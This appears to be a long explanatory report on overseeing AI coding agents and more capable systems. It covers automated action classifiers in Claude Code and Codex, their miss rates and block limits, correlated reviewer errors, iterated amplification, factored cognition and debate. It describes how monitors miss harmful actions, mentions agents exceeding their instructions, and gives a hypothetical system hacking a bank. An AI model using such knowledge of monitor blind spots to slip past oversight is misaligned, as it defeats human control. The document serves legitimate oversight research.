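A simple calculation shows when asking first is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the action is wrong, c the chance that the overseer would catch it, L the loss that nobody could recover afterwards, and a the cost of the overseer's time and the delay. Asking first pays if

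q × c × L > a

For the label, suppose q is 5%, c is 80%, and L is $5 because someone can easily rename it again. The question is worth 20 cents, less than the value of the time it takes to answer. For the backup, suppose q is 1%, c is 50%, and L is $500,000. The question is then worth $2,500. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the question would still be worth $680, but an expected loss of $4,320 would remain. A better review is therefore worth much more than a quick prompt for actions like this one.

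Sorting frees time for such reviews. If the programmer has 100 minutes, they can spend 20 seconds on each of the 300 commands or ten minutes on each of the ten that can't be undone. The shorter list may also keep them more alert, because harmful commands can make up more of it. If three of the 300 commands are harmful and two of those are among the ten, the harmful share of what the programmer reviews rises from 1% to 20%.

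The sorting can be wrong. A rule that looks for the word "delete" will miss a deletion inside `migrate.py`. An action's category can also change as work proceeds. If there are two copies of the invoices, deleting one is reversible because the other remains, but then deleting the other destroys the data. A sorter that classifies both deletions in advance will label both as safe. The system therefore has to recheck after every step what it can still restore. Software that judges each action can help with this, but it can also be wrong.

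Designers also have to choose what happens when nobody answers. An Aurora truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if it gets no reply. Waiting behind the stop line until the bus folded in its arms would have briefly delayed the car in Austin, while hitting a child would have been irreversible. A rule that a single "No" can't let a car pass a possible school bus would take that difference into account. But stopping can also cause harm. School Bus Fleet reports that in another incident in Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car.

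## Automated reviewers in place of the human

Sorting actions also takes attention, so the makers of coding agents now give much of this work to a second AI model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model called the classifier approves or blocks most of the risky actions. The billing programmer, who used to answer 300 prompts in an afternoon, might now see none.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Each action goes through a fixed order of checks, according to Anthropic's documentation:

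1. The user's own rules still come first, but auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review, with a few exceptions.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the task.

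The command `python3 migrate.py` therefore goes to the classifier even if the programmer once clicked "don't ask again" for Python.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removes the output because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. If the agent wrote `migrate.py` during the session, the classifier can read the whole script, which the programmer's prompt may not have shown. If the script was already in the project, the classifier may have little more than its name.

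The review has two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a second stage that reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, adding the second stage also raised the share of bad actions let through from about 7% to 17%.

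By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running downloaded code, changing a production database, or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. The user can override most of these rules with a specific instruction. For example, a force-push, which overwrites shared history, requires an instruction like "force-push this branch", and "clean up the repo" isn't specific enough. One built-in rule, against sending code or secrets to outsiders, applies whatever the user says in the conversation. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic's settings also let users replace the built-in lists, including the one that contains this rule.

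After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run there is nobody to prompt, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a similar reviewer for Codex, but this reviewer handles far fewer actions because the sandbox already limits what most commands can reach.

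| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project | Requests that would otherwise need approval, mostly to leave the sandbox |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages and agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the output of its commands |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then prompts return | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, then the agent's turn ends |
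| User's override | A specific instruction clears most rules | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At those rates, the billing agent's 300 commands would produce about 22 reviews, and the programmer would have to answer a question on about one in eleven such afternoons.

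Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer is no guarantee of security and isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### The commands the classifier missed

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that it allowed. Both stopped 137 of the commands, and both allowed the remaining 110.

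| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. With so few catches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so they did worse where a second opinion was most needed. Blocking a command whenever either the classifier or the testers flagged it would have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

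Checking every command the classifier allowed would also be very dull. Suppose again that 1% of commands are dangerous, and that the classifier blocks 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 commands, it would pass about 11 dangerous ones and 9,860 safe ones. A person who caught 5% of the dangerous commands that reached them would stop about one for every 18,000 commands they checked.

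Letting the person overrule each block could be worse, since the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier stopped. They might have been more careful if they had seen a warning first, but the study didn't test this. It also used only clearly dangerous commands, which a classifier should find easiest to catch.

Under the same assumptions, each classifier verdict would carry about 0.057 bits of information about whether a command is dangerous, nearly 40 times as much as a routine human click. This comparison is rough because the 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from Anthropic's own employees, but even with a much higher rate, the classifier would still be much more informative than the click on commands like these.

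Outside testers also tried to get harmful actions past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on the testers' deliberately difficult cases fell from 12% to 7%.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database.

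Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't randomised. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Anthropic that he switches from auto mode to checking each action by hand when he works on production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that can go badly wrong, and could have worse results even if manual review is just as good. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and the grading model may have made mistakes. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

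### When the request leaves out the rule

An independent test gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer approved.

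Across these tasks, the three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that the answer key ruled out and blocked between 10% and 37% of the legitimate ones. The differences in approval rates between the two groups of actions were small enough to be due to chance.

The reviewers were only partly at fault, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of any earlier command. Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

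| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Legitimate actions blocked, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

With stronger reviewing models, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the software treats a refusal as a block.

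The added sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. With it, none of the agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 new runs. The agent reads a sentence such as "change only the tables that belong to billing" before it can make a mistake. But the benchmark uses deliberately vague requests, and Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, whereas a real user may not think of the right rule in time.

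Reviewers can also lack information about what a command does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, found that reviewers who read only the text of a command couldn't reliably tell a harmful command from a harmless one with the same wording. Running the command in an isolated copy first and showing the reviewer what had changed helped a great deal. Their version of auto mode used a different classifier model from Anthropic's default, so the study is better evidence about text-only review than about Anthropic's product.

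### Errors that two models share

The main objection to automated review is that it doesn't remove the need for human oversight. The programmer now supervises a reviewer as well as an agent, and the two models may make the same mistakes. With the experiment files, both read the same vague request and filled in the missing details the same way. In Yang and colleagues' tests of Qwen Code, a single model was both agent and reviewer.

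Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how far errors overlap on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. They used the correlation φ, which is 0 if two raters err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. It was 0.60 between a Claude model and a Gemini model, and 0.41 between a model and a committee of three people. If two raters have the same error rate p, then

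P(second is wrong | first is wrong) = p + φ(1 − p)

The models and the committees were each wrong on somewhat more than a third of the questions. With p = 0.35, a second rater with independent errors would also be wrong on 35% of the first one's mistakes. With φ = 0.41 the figure is 62%, and with φ = 0.60 it is 74%. A second model still catches some errors, but far fewer than its own accuracy suggests. (These raters answered the same questions separately, so the overlap between an agent and its reviewer could be larger or smaller.)

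People may also see the reviewer's mistakes less often, because the user gets a notification when the classifier blocks an action but not when it lets a bad one run. Gusto found a block in about 10% of its session transcripts and took this as evidence that auto mode was working. That figure doesn't measure how many bad actions got through. Estimating that would require a random audit of the approved actions.

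### Dividing the cases between people and AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes using people where the AI is weakest. The researchers tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, which raters had to mark as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with it. If confidence was 62% or lower, people judged the sentence instead.

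On the 280 sentences sent to human raters, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, although the AI was better overall.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all sentences |
| --- | --- |
| Human majority | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence on the 280 | 91.3% |

The gain is modest because most errors never reached a person. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that a person saw. It was confident about the other 125.

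Jain and colleagues also compared nine kinds of assistance for the human raters. Search results with quoted evidence worked best, raising individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right without lowering it where the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the verdict was right but fell below that of unaided raters where it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate than giving them no help.

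Two follow-up studies suggest that the method doesn't transfer easily. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing cases by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those items.

Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement. On 12.7% of questions, people were right and the Claude model was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when they differed would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and raters, even the best rule for choosing between them in each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. People were also less useful as a check when they had AI assistance. Unaided committees were right on 36.7% of the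 questions the model got wrong, compared with 20.6% for committees that saw a list of AI-written candidate answers with reasons. The groups weren't randomised, so assistance may not explain the whole difference.

The raters in all three studies judged questions with a known answer. A user who supervises a coding agent also knows what they meant by the request, which the reviewer doesn't know. In most of the misses Anthropic examined among the 52 real cases, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A short question to the user could settle many such cases, though neither Anthropic nor Yang and colleagues have measured how many questions this would take. Users can already force a prompt for particular commands with an ask rule, but the rule matches the command's text and can miss the same action written differently.

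## Splitting a task into pieces small enough to check

An automated reviewer may share the agent's mistakes, and the billing programmer can't read 10,000 lines to check. Another approach keeps people as judges but shows each person only a small piece of the work. Yan and Lipton's essay example divided an output once, into an outline and its arguments. Iterated amplification, also known as iterated distillation and amplification, divides a task repeatedly until each piece is small enough for one person to handle.

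### How iterated amplification works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. No outside score shows which design is better, but a person could ask copies of an AI model to compare the designs' usefulness, costs and risks, and then weigh the answers. Each question can be split further. The question about costs, for example, can be split into construction and maintenance. The person applies their own values when choosing the questions and weighing the answers.

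Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person receives a question and asks copies of the model several smaller ones. After seeing the answers, the person answers the original question. Software records every decision.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person, both in choosing the smaller questions and in combining the answers.
3. This imitator and copies of the first model work through many more questions together, without the person.
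4. The first model trains on the results until it can give similar answers directly, without dividing the question. This is the distillation.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to answer those. The person can then rely on the model for easy questions and answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns to answer next. The method works only if a person with several copies of the model does at least slightly better than one copy alone.

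Hubinger (2020) explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that, with perfect training, the model would answer like an enormous tree of people who consult one another. If each question led to four smaller ones, a tree ten levels deep would have more than a million questions at the bottom. Nobody has to assemble this tree, because each round of training divides questions only once.

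Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. To find its position after 40 shuffles, the system splits the question into two smaller ones, where the item is after 20 shuffles and where 20 more would take it. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

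That would be a very large reduction in human feedback if it carries over to people. In these tests a hand-written program stood in for the person, and the paper acknowledges that the tests don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

### Mistakes in a tree of questions

Suppose every question splits into two, the splitting goes five levels deep, and each person makes a mistake on 1% of questions. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 questions. If every answer matters, the whole tree is right with probability 0.99⁶³, or 53%.

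If three people answer each question and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong answer falls to 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.0003, and the whole tree is right 98% of the time.

But this calculation holds only if the mistakes are independent. A misleading argument that persuades one person may persuade all three, and copies of a model trained to imitate that person may respond to it in the same way. To address this, Christiano proposed limiting what any one overseer sees.

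### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguished two types of overseer that earlier discussions had confused. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can read as much of the material as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this limit applies to the original question and to every answer that comes back. The low-bandwidth overseer can pass longer material to other copies of itself but cannot look at it.

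Christiano guesses in *Universality and security amplification* that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't, but has no firm view about where in between the danger starts. The table converts both sizes into bits, words and pixels.

| | 10⁸ inputs | 10³⁰ inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bits | 27 | 100 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

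Ordinary English is more predictable than arbitrary words, so more of it fits in the same number of bits. At one bit per character, 27 bits holds a phrase of four or five words, and 100 bits holds a sentence of about 17. The billing change, at 360,000 bits, would fill about 13,500 inputs of about 27 bits each.

Christiano's own numbers were not quite the size of a set. They were the number of questions someone could draw at random before finding one that corrupts the overseer, and Saunders recast them as a set of allowed inputs. In the original version, the complexity of a question Q is

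k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the chance that a person choosing questions at random, by a varied mixture of strategies, would come up with Q. A long but commonplace question can therefore be simpler than a short, strange one. Christiano expected to replace this definition with a better one.

### Why the limit is deliberate

Most methods in this field try to help the supervisor take in more information, but this one deliberately limits it. Christiano worries that an input could make a normally cooperative person stop cooperating, for example by presenting a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Shortening the input from a long document to two words leaves very little room for such an argument.

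The hope is that the simplest harmful input is more complex than the simplest questions the system needs. If so, and if every harder question can be broken into simpler ones, nobody has to read anything complex enough to be harmful.

Splitting a question makes it simpler if the pieces reveal little about the original question. For example, "When did [a] happen?", where [a] is an event the overseer passes along without reading, could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano estimates that if each question is split into 16 pieces, each piece must omit about 5 bits of information about the original.

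People can also check a small set of questions in advance. One person who tries a new question every 30 seconds during working hours gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people manage 2 million. Christiano guesses that a deliberate search would find harmful questions 10 to 1,000 times as often as random testing. The team's yearly work would then equal testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, which makes a set of 10⁸ a realistic target. A set of 10³⁰ would take the team 5 × 10²⁰ years, even using the most optimistic figure.

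Harmless pieces can add up to a harmful plan. Suppose one overseer answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What action is best according to those values?" Each question looks harmless, but together they produce an action that follows an approximate description of the user's wishes too literally. If the description of the billing project leaves out the backup, the best action by that description might be to delete the backup to save space. Christiano concedes that good sense alone wouldn't be enough, and that overseers would need to understand this problem and divide tasks in ways that avoid it.

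### An overseer made of table entries

If an overseer can receive only a finite set of inputs, someone could record the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with the resulting lookup table. Saunders points out that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should therefore also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could supervise it. All the reasoning has to come from how the system divides the task and combines the answers.

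Dividing a task into small pieces can lose skills that people can't put into words. Someone fluent in French and English can translate a whole sentence without being able to state the rules they follow, but they need to see the sentence to do it. If each overseer sees only one or two words, the translation gets worse. If the task is divided far enough, the system may have no knowledge of French and can only recommend a dictionary.

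Christiano accepts this loss and proposes dividing tasks anyway. The system would use outside sources, including human translators, to recover skills that its overseers had lost. It would still have to weigh the benefit of each source against the risk that the source would mislead it.

### From a cat to one pixel

Christiano thinks that a low-bandwidth overseer could still help to classify images, though not by looking at them. Take a picture of 64 by 64 pixels in 16 shades of grey, which holds up to 16,384 bits. Specifying one pixel takes 12 bits and its shade takes 4, so an overseer with a limit of 27 bits can handle both. The questions could run like this:

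1. Is the animal a cat? That depends partly on whether its ears are pointed.
2. Is the left ear pointed? It is if two edges meet at an angle of about 60 degrees.
3. Is there an edge along the left side of the ear? There is if the pixels on either side of a line differ in shade.
4. Is the pixel in column 20, row 13 darker than the one to its left?
5. What is the shade of the pixel in column 20, row 13?

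An overseer who sees only that pixel can answer the last question. The answers then go back up the list, and each overseer combines a few short replies. Together they conclude "it's a cat" from many pixels, though none of them has seen the whole picture.

The list leaves out the hard part, finding the ear, which amplification has to do by asking a great many other pixel questions. In a debate, one side can point to the ear, and the judge needs to look only at a pixel the two sides disagree about. Christiano played three rounds of such a game and, in a comment that Saunders quotes, expected the honest side to win quite easily.

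Cats are an easy case because people can describe how they differ from dogs. Most people can tell two similar-looking friends apart in a second, but few could turn the difference into questions about edges and angles, as step 2 requires.

### Dai's objections

Wei Dai, who had proposed the translation example, extended it to helpfulness in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (Corrigibility here means roughly being helpful to users while keeping them in control.) People understand an ambiguous request partly through knowledge they can't put into words. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and often wouldn't notice that they were ambiguous. If asked to make money, a system with such an overseer might hack into a bank because it didn't know that its user would object.

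Dai also doubted that outside sources could fill the gap. If the system shows a human expert large pieces of a problem, it may corrupt the expert and learn something wrong. With small pieces, it loses the same knowledge as before.

Saunders replied that the overseer wouldn't have to notice every ambiguity alone in 15 minutes, because AI researchers could spend a long time in advance working out how to handle each kind of input, then train the overseers. Dai answered that such training would amount to giving people a program to execute, making them "human transistors", so the researchers might as well run the program on a computer.

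Christiano gave two reasons for not doing so. The program might be far too slow to run directly, and amplification could train a model to approximate it quickly. Also, people with small inputs can express much more than hand-written code. He agreed that a small set of simple responses couldn't reliably detect ambiguity at first, but hoped the system would learn to as it grew. He called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection.

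This reply drops the claim that the overseer has good judgement and claims instead that good judgement will develop from very simple parts without anything going wrong on the way. No experiment in the discussion supports the new claim, and Saunders was unsure whether any input size is both large enough for competence and small enough for safety.

Another objection is that developers might not use the method even if it were safe. Evan Hubinger, who wrote *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), told Dai around that time that systems trained with a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive with those trained in other ways. Hubinger preferred to filter out strange inputs and let overseers read more. Hubinger's 2020 overview raises a similar doubt about amplification in general. If hard problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce,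 the trained model won't solve them either.

### Ought's film reviews

The research organisation Ought tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step. It called the general idea factored cognition, which means dividing complex thinking among people who each have little context.

In Ought's 2020 experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step of the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed.

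The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. After seeing the results, Ought chose a separate passing standard for each row of the table, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
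| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Single steps of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The first two rows include two extra reviews.) The evidence helped the judges, but the results don't show that the longer arguments worked better than quotations alone. Under two other passing standards, accuracy for the longer arguments fell to 59% and 55%. Even in the best case, the final verdict gave only about 0.16 bits of information on whether the claim was true, and producing it took an average of 32 human judgements.

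Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so combining their answers helped less than Ought had expected. Under one of the weaker standards, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The details that made this clear were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could show that they were adults.

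The billing change could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one function adds the monthly fee on the first of the month, and another adds it when a customer changes plan. Each function matches its description, so two people who check them separately will approve both. But together the functions charge some customers twice. To catch this, someone has to think to ask whether any other function adds the fee.

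Ought proposed larger trees, simpler steps and rebuttals in the second expert's own words. These changes are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them. Its judges also read whole sentences and quotations, which makes them high-bandwidth overseers by Saunders's definition. Inputs of 27 bits would be much harder to work with.

### Summaries of summaries

In 2021, OpenAI used decomposition to train a version of GPT-3 to summarise books (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). To judge a summary of a novel directly, a person would first have to read the novel, which takes about seven hours for 100,000 words at Brysbaert's reading speed. The model instead learned to summarise short sections, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each stage, which they could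 do quickly without having read the book.

Suppose each summary shortens 1,000 words to 100. The novel then needs 100 summaries at the first level, ten at the second and one at the top. Checking one means reading 1,100 words, which takes less than five minutes. Checking all 111 would take eight and a half hours, longer than reading the novel, but many people could share the work, and a developer can train on a sample of them.

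The model wrote sensible summaries of entire books, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. A separate model that answered questions about books using only these summaries got competitive results, so the summaries kept a fair amount of the content.

Someone who compares the top summary with the ten below it can't tell whether those ten are accurate. They also can't restore a detail that an earlier summary left out. If a letter in chapter 2 explains the ending, the first-level summariser may omit it because it works without seeing the ending. Newer models can process a whole novel at once, which avoids this problem, but a person who checks their summaries still reads at the same speed.

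### Larger gaps in ability

An educated person could judge book summaries and film reviews with enough time. Iterated amplification is also supposed to work when the model becomes more capable than its overseer, but newer work gives some reason for caution. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight in several levels, in which weaker systems help oversee stronger ones. It measures ability in Elo points, the unit used for chess ratings, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the system was 400 points stronger than the original overseer, and less often at larger gaps. These figures are for chains of overseers, not people checking pieces of a long output, so they don't measure how well decomposition works, but they suggest that adding levels won't by itself make up for a large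 difference in ability.

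## Debate: judging a long argument by reading a few bits

Iterated amplification splits a task into pieces, but someone still has to check enough of the pieces to find a mistake. Debate gives that search to a second AI system, which has a reason to find the worst piece and show it to the overseer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly.

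### The rules of the game

Papers on debate usually call the two AI debaters Alice and Bob. In the simplest version:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The overseer, acting as judge, reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most true and useful things.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

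After training, a developer can use the opening answers without holding a debate. A reward model can also stand in for the human judge in most debates.

Suppose two debaters are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was enough to show that Alaska wasn't the best answer. Holding debaters to their first answers keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint, and a debate follows only one path through it.

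*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to the billing project. One debater writes a large code change, and the other says one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge has to check only the version number.

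The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard this as a question for experiments, and the answer may differ between subjects.

### Why perfect play reaches PSPACE

To see how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast program and assume that both debaters play perfectly. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

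On its own, the program can answer only easy questions. If one debater can show it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. If an opponent can reply, it can settle whether some move works against every possible reply. Each further turn extends this to questions with one more move or reply. When the number of turns can grow polynomially too, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

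For example, Alice claims that there are 82,025 primes up to 2²⁰, which is about a million. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, and she answers 43,390, which leaves 38,635 for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 subtractions and one test instead of a million tests. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, no computer could ever finish the count directly, but the debate would take only 1,000 rounds.

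Bob has to know which half is wrong every time, and no real system would know that for a range that large. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### A digit seen through six pixels

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the image, but the judge didn't. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, four or six in all, and the judge then decided which of the two digits was more likely. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could pick misleading ones.

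The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. A search program played the debaters, trying 10,000 continuations before each move.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change its digit | Debate, liar names its digit first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column uses a strict standard, counting an image as a success only if the honest debater could beat all nine false digits. Making the liar commit to a digit helped a lot, since a liar who can change its story has many more ways to win. Most of the lies that still worked involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest debater couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have a line.

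This is good evidence that a judge can learn more from well-chosen pixels than from random ones, even when an opponent chooses half of them. The experiment did not test human judgement, because no person took part. Irving and colleagues did play the one-pixel cat game with people and found it extremely difficult to lie, but those games were informal.

### Counting the judge's queries

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how much of a debate the judge has to read. Let f be a function that takes n bits and returns 0 or 1. For a given input x, Alice argues that f(x) = 0 and Bob argues that f(x) = 1. They can write as much as they like. The judge reads single bits of the input or the debate, and can use the bits already read to choose the next one. Each bit read counts as one judge query.

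The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of queries for which some set of rules lets the honest side win on every input, whatever the other side does. An upper limit comes from a method called cross-examination:

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3

Here size is the number of gates in a circuit that computes f. A gate takes two bits and returns one. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The proof describes a debate:

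1. Alice writes down a value for every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. He can also name the final gate if Alice has given it the value 1, since that contradicts her own claim.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named, which takes log₂(size) queries.
4. The judge reads Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which takes three more. If Bob's complaint is correct, he wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

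The honest side can always win. If f(x) is 0, Alice can write down the true values. Every gate then follows from its inputs and the final value is 0, so Bob has nothing to point to. If f(x) is 1 and Alice writes 1 at the final gate, Bob names that gate. If she writes 0 there, at least one gate must be wrong, because correct values throughout would have led to 1, and Bob names a gate that is wrong.

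For a circuit with a million gates, a gate's number takes 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9), and the judge reads 23 bits in all. Doubling the number of gates adds only one bit. Software could use the 20-bit number to look up the gate for a human judge, who would then check only that gate. Alice still has to write a million values and Bob has to go through them, but DQC measures only how many bits the judge reads.

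Some circuits are large but shallow, meaning every path from the input to the final gate is short. For these, the debaters can instead walk back from the final gate towards the input, taking turns to choose the next wire. The judge reads the path and one input bit, so the number of queries is at most the circuit's depth plus one.

### The fewest queries that can work

No rules can do much better than this when the answer depends on every bit of the input. A judge who makes ℓ queries looks at one place first, then at one of two places, then at one of four, and so on, which is fewer than 2^ℓ places over all possible debates. If 2^ℓ is no larger than n, there is an input bit the judge never reads. Since the answer depends on that bit, there are two inputs that differ only in that bit and have different correct answers. The judge can't tell them apart, so whichever side can force a win on one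 can force a win on the other, and one of those verdicts is wrong. The judge therefore needs at least log₂ n queries.

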